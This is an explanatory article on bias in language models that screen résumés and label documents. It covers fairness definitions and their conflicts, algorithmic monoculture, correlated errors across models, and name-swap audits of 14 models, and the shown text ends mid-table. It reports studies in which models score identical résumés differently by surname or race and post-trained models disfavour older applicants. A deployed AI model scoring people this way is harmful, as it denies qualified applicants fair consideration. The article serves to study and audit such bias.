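# Bias in language models that classify, rank and label, and how it is audited

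## How language models classify, rank and label

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text, scores or numerical representations in response to an input. Employers, lenders, hospitals and government agencies use these models to write and to make judgments, such as whether an applicant deserves an interview, which search result comes first or what category a document belongs in. Bias in these judgments is a systematic preference that the task does not justify, whether for a group of people, a style of writing or the last item in a list. An audit is a systematic test for such bias.

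Automated decision-making is the wider practice of using software to make or shape decisions, and legal definitions differ on how much a person must do before a decision stops counting as automated. Under UK law, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, according to *Meaningful human involvement* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. California's employment rules are broader and cover any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, as quoted in JD Supra's *California’s Wait Is Nearly Over*. If a tool grades applicants and a recruiter then weighs every file, the tool is an automated-decision system in California, but the recruiter's decisions are not solely automated under UK law.

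Classifying means putting an item into one of several categories. Each item can be judged separately, so a screening tool could pass every applicant or none. Ranking means putting items in order, so someone comes last even if every applicant is strong. Labelling means attaching a description to a text, such as "complaint" or "consulting contract", for a person or another program to use later. It is technically a form of classifying, but the labels are often counted or entered in a spreadsheet without the text, and few people go back to the original.

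Commercial products mix these tasks. *Talent Fit AI Brief*, from the recruitment-software company Employ, describes a tool that gives each applicant a yes or no without regard to the other applicants. Workday's *Concept* (2023), a help page for a rival product, describes grades from A to D and suggests that recruiters with many applicants sort by grade, which turns the categories into a ranking.

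### One résumé through a screening system

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a screening experiment that used a résumé written by a language model. The résumé is for a backend software engineer, who builds the parts of an application that users don't see. The applicant has three years' experience in the programming language Go and the three skills the job requires: REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data), SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. One line mentions designing tables in PostgreSQL, a database program that uses SQL.

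An applicant who sends this résumé to a large employer may first have to fill in a short form. The ICO's *Key findings*, from its talks with employers, describe yes-or-no "kill questions" that filter people out, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The regulator treats these as fixed rules rather than decisions, because the software weighs nothing. The rest of the process does involve weighing. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), written jointly with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, divides it into five stages: parsing, representation, scoring, shortlisting and a final human decision.

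**Text extraction.** Parsing software extracts the words from the PDF and sorts them into fields such as employer, dates and skills. Résumé layouts vary widely, and the software makes mistakes. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) list scanning errors and rare job titles among the things that can prevent a qualified person from being found. A parser that handles some languages or countries' conventions better than others puts some applicants at a disadvantage before any model has assessed their skills.

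**Embedding match.** Early applicant-tracking software, as *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) recounts, searched for exact terms and scored a résumé by how often they appeared. If the advertisement asked for "relational databases", our engineer's PostgreSQL line would have earned nothing. Newer systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that software can match texts by how close their numbers are. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*,

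cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where the top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) the answer is 24/25, or 0.96; identical directions give 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and "PostgreSQL" lands near "relational databases" because the two turn up in similar contexts in the training text.

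The same mechanism can introduce a preference. If the name of a college or a hobby appears mostly alongside one kind of job, the numbers can reflect that association, and no single number is labelled in a way that would let an inspector find it. Such a preference matters because this step discards so many people. In one test of *Mira-Embeddings-V1* (2026), an embedding model for recruitment, each search kept 200 résumés out of 44,138. A larger language model then scored those 200 on career, skills, education and innovation. The other 99.5 percent never reached it, and as Zhao and Wei point out, even a perfect ranking step cannot recover a candidate whom the search has left out.

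If the engineer has not been screened out, a program inserts the résumé into a prompt, the written input to the language model. The prompt in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a research system for screening résumés, also contains a persona for the model to adopt, an instruction, the criteria, and a few example résumés. Employ tells its model to act as a recruiter and to disregard age, race, gender and disability.

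How the model responds to such an instruction depends on two rounds of training, neither of which involves the employer. In the first, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model learns which words go together, including which names and places tend to accompany which occupations. The second round, called post-training, shapes how the model follows instructions and what preferences it has. Typically, people or other models supply good answers or rate competing ones, and the developer adjusts the model towards the favoured kind. Raters who reward fluent, confident prose may unintentionally train the model to favour fluent, confident job applicants too.

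The wording of the criteria adds further preferences. Under the prompt published with *ConFit v3* (2026), a résumé-ranking system, a candidate is a worse match the more mandatory criteria they fail. These criteria include degree level, licences and technical skills, so on a plain reading, a missing degree counts as much as a missing skill. Zhao and Wei use a fictional search for a "senior retrieval engineer" to illustrate how software can also turn a preference for multilingual work into a strict requirement, or assume that a candidate whose résumé doesn't mention work authorisation lacks it. A criterion such as "good cultural fit" is even less precise, so the model has to interpret it based on its training.

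Some vendors put guardrails at this point. In Greenhouse's matching tool, which runs on OpenAI's models, recruiters choose and weight the criteria. The software blocks protected attributes such as gender, and it warns when a skill might be a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute.

**The answer.** The decision format is the form in which the prompt requests a judgment. Roy and colleagues compared six.

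| Decision format | What the model returns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Shortlist or reject | How close the call was |
| Coarse grade | A category from 1 to 5 | Which grades go forward |
| Score | A number from 0 to 100 | Where the cut-off lies |
| Rubric | Present, absent or unclear, for each qualification | How much each qualification counts |
| Pair | The stronger of two candidates, or a tie | Whether either is good enough |
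| List | An order of four candidates | How far down the list to go |

The choice of format matters even when the résumé and the model stay the same. When Roy and colleagues deleted the three required skills from the engineer's résumé, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. Under the yes-or-no format, the same model shortlisted the stripped résumé every time, so an employer would have seen no difference between this applicant and one who had the skills. Pairs and lists introduce a different problem called position bias, in which the model favors an item because of where it appears in the prompt.

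A vendor can also calculate the final score without the model. PageUp, which sells recruitment software, explains in its *AI Transparency Statement* that a language model extracts skills from the résumé and the job description, and a fixed formula then computes how well they match. The formula treats equal inputs equally, but the model also proposes how much each skill should weigh. Unless a recruiter changes those weights, any preference in them affects the result.

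Turning a score into a yes-or-no decision requires a cut-off. Roy and colleagues estimated each model's own cut-off by finding the score that best reproduced its yes-or-no answers. The cut-off was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, so a score of 65 is a pass for the first two models and a fail for the other two. If an employer keeps the same cut-off when its vendor switches models, its hiring standard changes, perhaps without the employer noticing.

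**Shortlist and human review.** After the software sorts the remaining applicants, a recruiter is supposed to take over. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that an application below the threshold may be rejected before any recruiter can review it. Even when recruiters can see every application, the order affects which ones they read closely. The ICO describes a manager whose tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review them all, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager submitted them.

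The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on conversations with more than 30 employers and concludes that many likely rely on solely automated decisions, although most of them believed their tools only supported human ones. The employers volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding indicates that the practice is common but not how common.

### A document that receives a label

Labelling a document involves fewer stages, and its weak points are easier to see. In 2025 the US government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, used a language model to flag Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as "munchable", meaning candidates for cancellation. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the prompts. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the label depended on the opening pages. The prompt referred to "core medical/benefits" and to necessary consultants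 without defining either. The model had to decide what each term covered, and a reader of the resulting list could not have told how it had decided. The department told ProPublica that its employees review contracts several times before cancelling or reducing any. That review could catch a contract the model wrongly flagged, but it could catch one wrongly passed over only if the reviewers also looked at contracts the model had not flagged.

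When social scientists label large numbers of texts, they define the labels in a codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the codebook as part of the measuring instrument and separates three reasons why a model's label may differ from the reference label: the model failed to apply a clear rule (the only one of the three that is the model's error), the codebook didn't settle the point, or the reference label is itself doubtful.

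A language model may not follow the definition it is given for a label. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tested codebooks that gave familiar labels different definitions. Across three codebooks for political texts, the models rarely treated the new definition as authoritative, and fine-tuning, a form of post-training on labelled examples, reinforced the original meaning. The wording of a prompt can also affect the labels. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that one model can return significantly different labels when prompts with the same meaning are worded differently, particularly on interpretive tasks. Two researchers with the same question and the same texts could therefore reach different findings because they worded their prompts differently.

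### Systems that learned from past decisions

Much of the early concern about automated hiring was about software trained on an organisation's own records. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program built to reproduce its selectors' past choices, and the program marked down women and people with non-European names. Amazon abandoned an experimental résumé scorer that had learned from a decade of applications, mostly from men, and penalised the word "women's". The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives the same pattern as a reason for regulation, using the example of a tool that rejects women because it mimics a male-dominated workforce.

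Recruitment platforms also learned from clicks and applications, but these records are ambiguous. A person who never applied for a job may have been unsuited to it, or uninterested, or, as Zhao and Wei note, may never have seen the advertisement.

A prompted language model does not need an employer's hiring history. Employ states that it does not train on hiring outcomes, which removes one well-known way for a model to repeat an employer's past preferences. The model's preferences come instead from its general training text, its post-training and the prompt, and all customers whose vendors use the same model share the first two. An auditor can no longer look for the cause of a bias in one company's personnel files. The older design is still in use, however. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* describes a grading tool that compares new candidates with a pool it builds from an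 employer's past candidates.

### Why the reasons are hard to see

If our engineer is turned down and asks why, trade secrecy may be the first obstacle. PageUp says the providers of its underlying models do not disclose their training data beyond published documentation, and Employ reserves the right to replace one closed model with another without telling customers. Punzi and colleagues write that under EU law, a company building a hiring tool on someone else's model receives only part of the technical documentation that regulators can obtain. A court, a regulator or a contract could still make whoever holds this information share it.

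Even under a disclosure order, vendors and employers can't produce records that nobody kept. Repeating a decision requires the exact prompt, the model version and settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the answer. PageUp notes that Amazon's cloud service, which runs its model, does not store or log prompts and answers. That protects applicants' privacy, but a record exists only if the vendor or the employer saves one. Greenhouse keeps a history of the criteria that applied when each applicant received a match category, and the California Civil Rights Council now requires employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years.

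A model turns a résumé into a score through arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, which do not form a rule that a person can read. Punzi and colleagues therefore count even open models, whose numbers anyone can download, as opaque. A model asked for its reasons produces more text, which may or may not describe how it computed the score. Roy and colleagues checked whether such reasons agreed with the résumé and the screening rules, but noted that agreement does not show that the reasons describe the computation accurately.

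### Unequal treatment, unequal results and harmful associations

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. For example, a system might give an engineer's résumé a lower score when the only change is a name that suggests the applicant is Black. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a system might mark down every applicant with a year's gap in employment. If more women than men have taken time out to raise children, the system rejects more women, and the employer then has to show that the gap matters for the job.

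Disparate treatment and disparate impact require different tests. To test for disparate treatment, an auditor changes only the signal of identity in an application. To test for disparate impact, an auditor compares results across groups of real or realistic applicants. A tool can pass one test and fail the other. Greenhouse has an outside firm run both. Employ removes identifying information before the model receives a résumé, which prevents one form of disparate treatment but would not prevent disparate impact from a rule on employment gaps.

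A harmful association in text is different from a biased decision. A model that keeps pairing surnames from a disadvantaged caste with menial jobs in its stories spreads a stereotype, which is harmful even if no applicant loses an interview. The association may or may not carry over when the same model scores a résumé against a list of skills, and a model that writes inoffensive prose may still score applicants unfairly. Roy and colleagues criticize audits for frequently reporting associations without establishing any consequence for decisions, and they measured the two separately. They found no statistically significant relation between an Indian applicant's surname group and the score or shortlisting. Scores for individual pairs of résumés still differed, in both directions. One model gave a 30 and a 70 to two versions of a surgeon's résumé that were identical except for the surname.

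## What theory says about fair scores and shared models

To check a system for unfairness, an auditor needs a computable definition of fairness. Several sensible definitions exist, and most systems cannot satisfy them all. Researchers proved this after a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending.

ProPublica analysed risk scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' figures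 were correct but that they were using different definitions of fairness.

### Four definitions of fairness

Imagine a tool that advances or rejects job applicants, and suppose that somebody knows which applicants are truly suitable.

Selection rates are equal when the same share of each group advances. An auditor can check this without knowing who is suitable, and the impact ratio used in US employment rules is based on this criterion.

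The equal error rates standard requires the tool to have the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR) in each group. The FPR is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool advances, and the FNR is the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects. ProPublica applied this standard.

Equal predictive value means that, of the applicants who advance, the same share is suitable in every group. That was Northpointe's standard. Calibration, a related standard, applies to each score separately, so applicants who score 70 should be equally likely to be suitable, whatever their group.

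Counterfactual fairness requires the tool to give each individual the same result it would have given if that person had belonged to another group. It is the hardest of the four to check, because nobody can observe the life that person would have had. A man might have gone to a different school and had a different career if he had been born a woman, but an experiment that swaps the name on a résumé leaves the school and career unchanged.

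### Why the definitions conflict

A group's base rate, *p*, is the share of its members who have the property that the tool is looking for, such as suitability for a job. Chouldechova showed that the base rate ties the error rates to the predictive value (PPV):

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula comes from counting people. The suitable applicants who advance make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. The ratio of unsuitable to suitable people among those who advance is (1 − PPV)/PPV, or one to four if the predictive value is 0.8. Multiplying the two gives the unsuitable people who advance as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives them as a share of all unsuitable people.

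For example, a tool might have a predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, one with a base rate of 50 percent and the other with 25 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 250 |
| Suitable and advanced | 400 | 200 |
| Unsuitable and advanced | 100 | 50 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
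| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |

The tool's recommendations are equally reliable for both groups, and it misses the same share of suitable applicants in each. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is three times as likely to be recommended as one from the other group.

Suppose the employer insists on equal false positive rates and keeps the predictive value at 0.8. It cannot raise group B's rate to 20 percent, because the tool would have to advance 600 suitable applicants from a group that has only 250. It could lower group A's rate to 6.7 percent, but the tool would then reject 73 percent of group A's suitable applicants, compared with 20 percent of group B's.

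In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If the tool's predictive values and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, this difference in base rates would still have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because the tool missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

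Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, with no cut-off involved. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for suitable people in both groups, and the same average score for unsuitable people in both groups. The core of the conflict takes only a few lines. If scores are calibrated probabilities, a group's average score equals its base rate. Call the average score of suitable people *y* and that of unsuitable people *x*. Then

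*p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*).

If both groups have the same *x* and *y*, the right-hand side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal. The one exception is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the fraction is undefined and the scores are perfect.

The conflict disappears when the groups have equal base rates or when prediction is perfect. It also shrinks as a situation approaches either case, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can be nearly satisfied only close to one of them. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing software with people doesn't avoid the conflict.

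*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that a tool can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool decides at random.

The amount of unfairness that remains in practice varies. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) used the COMPAS data to search for the decision rule that came closest to equal error rates while keeping predictive values equal. On the paper's measure, the remaining gap was 0.146, where zero means equal error rates. The rule was right about 65 percent of the time.

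The choice of which fairness definition to give up depends partly on whom the errors harm, and the theorems do not settle it. A false positive from COMPAS can mean a harsher penalty for the defendant. In hiring, a false positive gives someone an undeserved interview, and the person harmed is the suitable applicant who was turned away. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting crime.

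The theorems also cannot show that a particular hiring tool is unfair, because showing this requires data that employers rarely have. An employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them, so it usually does not know how many suitable applicants its tool rejected. Recorded base rates may also be wrong. Police records, for instance, count arrests, and some groups may be arrested more often for the same behaviour.

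### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

COMPAS performs one task, but the same language model may score a résumé, summarise a medical note and draft an email. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that such a model cannot be made fair in general under any one of the standard definitions.

Anthis and colleagues argue in part that the old remedy of leaving the protected characteristic out of the data is hard to apply to language models. A lender can delete the column for gender, but the text that trains a language model has no such column. Gender, age and nationality appear throughout it, and models can guess an author's personal characteristics from ordinary Reddit posts. They give the example of a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal, where removing Portugal would remove the explanation.

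They also argue that error rates and selection rates have to be computed for a particular population, such as defendants in one county, and a model that people use everywhere has no obvious population. Tasks also differ in what information they require. A lender should ignore gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex, so removing that information from a model to suit the lender would make it less useful to the doctor.

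These points are persuasive about the model as a whole, but less so about a screening tool that uses one model, one prompt and one set of criteria for one kind of job, because that tool has a population, the people who apply. In *Bring Your Own Prompts*, Bouchard (2024) proposes evaluating each use case, defined as a model together with the prompts it will receive. For tasks that classify people, he returns to the standard definitions of fairness and recommends comparing false negatives across groups when a positive decision helps the person, and false positives when it punishes them. Roy and colleagues take a similar view of hiring, and treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including its rules, prompts and permissions.

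Bouchard, of the healthcare company CVS Health, tested five models on five sets of prompts. The results varied far more between sets of prompts than between models, which supports evaluating the use case. However, his experiments covered generated text, not classification.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) comes closer to a screening decision. It asked models to estimate whether people earned more than $50,000 a year and checked calibration by race. Two models, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, gave Black people lower scores than white or Asian people who were equally likely to be high earners. The other models showed no gap as striking. Researchers can therefore apply a standard definition of fairness to a language model once the task is fixed, but results vary by model.

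Anthis and colleagues would not object to any of this, since they also recommend evaluations for specific contexts and acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically. Their claim of "impossibility" is a judgment about what is feasible, unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

Two of their concerns still apply to a narrow screener. One is that fairness does not compose, meaning that two fair steps can make an unfair system. Suppose a search step and a scoring step each pass 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women when an auditor tests them separately on everyone. If both steps pass the same 50 men but agree on only 25 of the women, 50 men and 25 women get through. An auditor has to test the whole sequence to see this gap.

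The choice of population can also change an audit's result, even for a single vendor. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained about 4.2 million real applications from pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a difference too small to prompt scrutiny under the usual US guideline. When each job was analyzed separately, about 11 percent of positions had a disparity against Black applicants large enough to prompt scrutiny. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

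### When many employers use the same model

All of these definitions apply to one system at a time, but most job seekers apply to several employers. If five employers each reject half their applicants, and their decisions are independent, about 3 percent of the people who apply to all five are rejected by every one. If the five use the same model in the same way, the figure is 50 percent. Researchers call this reliance on a shared model algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

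*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared model can lead to worse hires overall, even when it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. The recruiters make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

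An invented example shows the problem. Three people apply, and only one is a good candidate. A recruiter ranks that candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 25 percent and last 15 percent. The algorithm does better, with 65, 22 and 13 percent.

- If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate unless the algorithm ranks that person last. That makes 87 percent.
- If both firms use recruiters, the first firm misses the good candidate 40 percent of the time. The second firm then looks with fresh eyes and misses 27.5 percent of the time. Both miss in 11 percent of cases, so one of them hires the good candidate in 89 percent.

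The algorithm is the better tool, but the firms do worse when both use it than when both use recruiters. Still, neither has a reason to give it up. If the other firm uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of getting the good candidate from 44.5 to 47.7 percent. If the other firm already uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 42.7 to 43.5 percent.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen however accurate the recruiters are, provided that two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm is better off when the firm that hires before it uses a less accurate ranking. The theorem guarantees that some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters will cause the problem, but a sufficiently accurate one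 won't.

Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that critics exaggerate the danger of shared models. The paper points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one, and a shared model changes who they are. Varied models can also exclude people, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second may never get an offer. Whether a shared model makes it more likely that a whole racial or gender group is left out depends on what one assumes about the models. If every available model had an extreme bias against some group, relying on one model would guarantee that a group was shut out. If no model had such a bias, relying on one would guarantee that no group was shut out, while using a mixture of models would not guarantee this.

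This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but it is weaker for someone who needs an interview, because employers can interview more or fewer people without changing the number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan set interviews aside because they consider them worth little unless they lead to a job. They accept that independent judgments can pick better candidates overall, though a single system that combined many models might do as well. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived an upper limit on the total loss in another model of a hiring market and found no grave risk to overall welfare there.

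### How much do different models' mistakes overlap?

Employers do not all buy the same model, but different models may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. An employer that buys the best model from a rival vendor may therefore add less variety than it expects.

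They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and used the ratings to simulate a market. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 percent of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of the 20 percent were presumably a poor fit, and any competent recruiter would have rejected them. When Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm filled one job, applicants who found work tended to get firms they liked better if the firms shared a model, because the highest-rated applicants had several offers to choose from.

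The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones seem to agree with each other more. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences models and human readers pick out of a document. Pairs of models from 2024 scored 0.056 and pairs from 2026 scored 0.178, where zero is the overlap expected by chance. The 2026 score is more than four times the score for two human readers. Because there is no right answer about which sentences to pick, these scores measure shared preferences rather than shared errors.

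Work on estimation and forecasting does measure error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. After allowing for extreme values, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found error correlations of roughly 0.65 among 15 small models asked for rough numerical estimates. Unlike Kim and colleagues, it found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike.

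For someone whom every employer rejects, what matters is how often all the models fail at once, and this cannot be calculated from correlations between pairs of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes this point and measures joint failure directly. All 17 models were wrong at once on 5.2 percent of the questions in a mathematics test. In a graduate-level science test, each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Joint failure has to be measured for each task, and neither of these tests involved hiring.

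In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) measured how often language models reject the same job candidates. They gave ten open models, each before and after post-training, a job advertisement and two candidates, and asked which one to call for an interview. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6 to 17.3 percent.

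Most of the increase came from the models paying more attention to qualifications after post-training, as employers want, so they agreed more about which applicants were stronger. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. Candidates over 45 were excluded 20.1 percent of the time, compared with 14.5 percent for equally qualified candidates under 35. The models were fairly small and saw short structured profiles instead of full résumés.

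In the pymetrics data on real applicants, 4 percent of people who applied to ten positions received a negative recommendation for all ten, significantly more than unrelated decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But an applicant would have to try about 25 models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were unrelated.

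Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment were no more concentrated than chance would predict. The comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor. The invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and even recruiters working independently would tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they could not separate its effect from that of the shared vendor. The pymetrics models were also not language models, and they reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, which ties decisions together more closely than separate readings of a résumé might.

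Neither the theory nor these experiments can show how often language models shut the same people out of real jobs. That depends on which employers use which models, and employers with the same model may still use different criteria or cut-off scores. Vendors that serve many employers hold records that could show how often it happens, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that government agencies explore using their investigative powers to obtain them.

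## Experiments that change only the applicant's name

Researchers rarely get to see a vendor's records, but they can send in their own applications. In a correspondence audit, they submit applications that are identical except for a signal of identity, usually the name. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups of applicants are advanced. If researchers assign the names at random and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the names caused it, so the audit directly tests for disparate treatment.

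### The original experiments on employers

The best-known correspondence audit is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They picked first names that were distinctive of Black or white babies in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the records but which many people did not recognise as Black.

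Bertrand and Mullainathan answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a white-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan calculated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as about eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for those with Black-sounding names.

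For most advertisements the names made no visible difference, usually because nobody got a call. Employers favoured the white-named applicants in 8.4 percent of cases and the Black-named ones in 3.5 percent. The difference between those two figures is the evidence of discrimination, as it is in the audits of language models below.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 25 percent. The researchers sent enough applications to each company to compare companies as well. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies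 favoured men and others favoured women.

Researchers can give a model exactly the same résumé under two names if it keeps no memory between requests, which makes a model easier to audit than an employer in this respect. An employer who received both copies would become suspicious, so field researchers vary the details and rely on random assignment to even them out. But nobody acts on the model's answer, and the test leaves out the other applicants, the employer's own criteria and the recruiter.

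### Fourteen models and one question

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design of Kline and colleagues to 14 models that eight developers released between May 2023 and April 2026. They started with about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each, they built four pairs of candidates, which gave 24,024 complete pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names.

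The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and gave it the job's title, employer, location and date, along with one candidate's profile. The model had to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero to keep randomness out of the answers. They also switched off the hidden reasoning that models in the GPT-5 family otherwise do before answering.

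In the table below, a positive gap favours white or male names and a negative gap favours Black or female names. The 95 percent interval is the range of racial gaps that fit the data reasonably well.

| Model | "Yes" rate | Only white name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Racial gap, points (95% interval) | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 |
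| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not reported |
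| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |
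| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |

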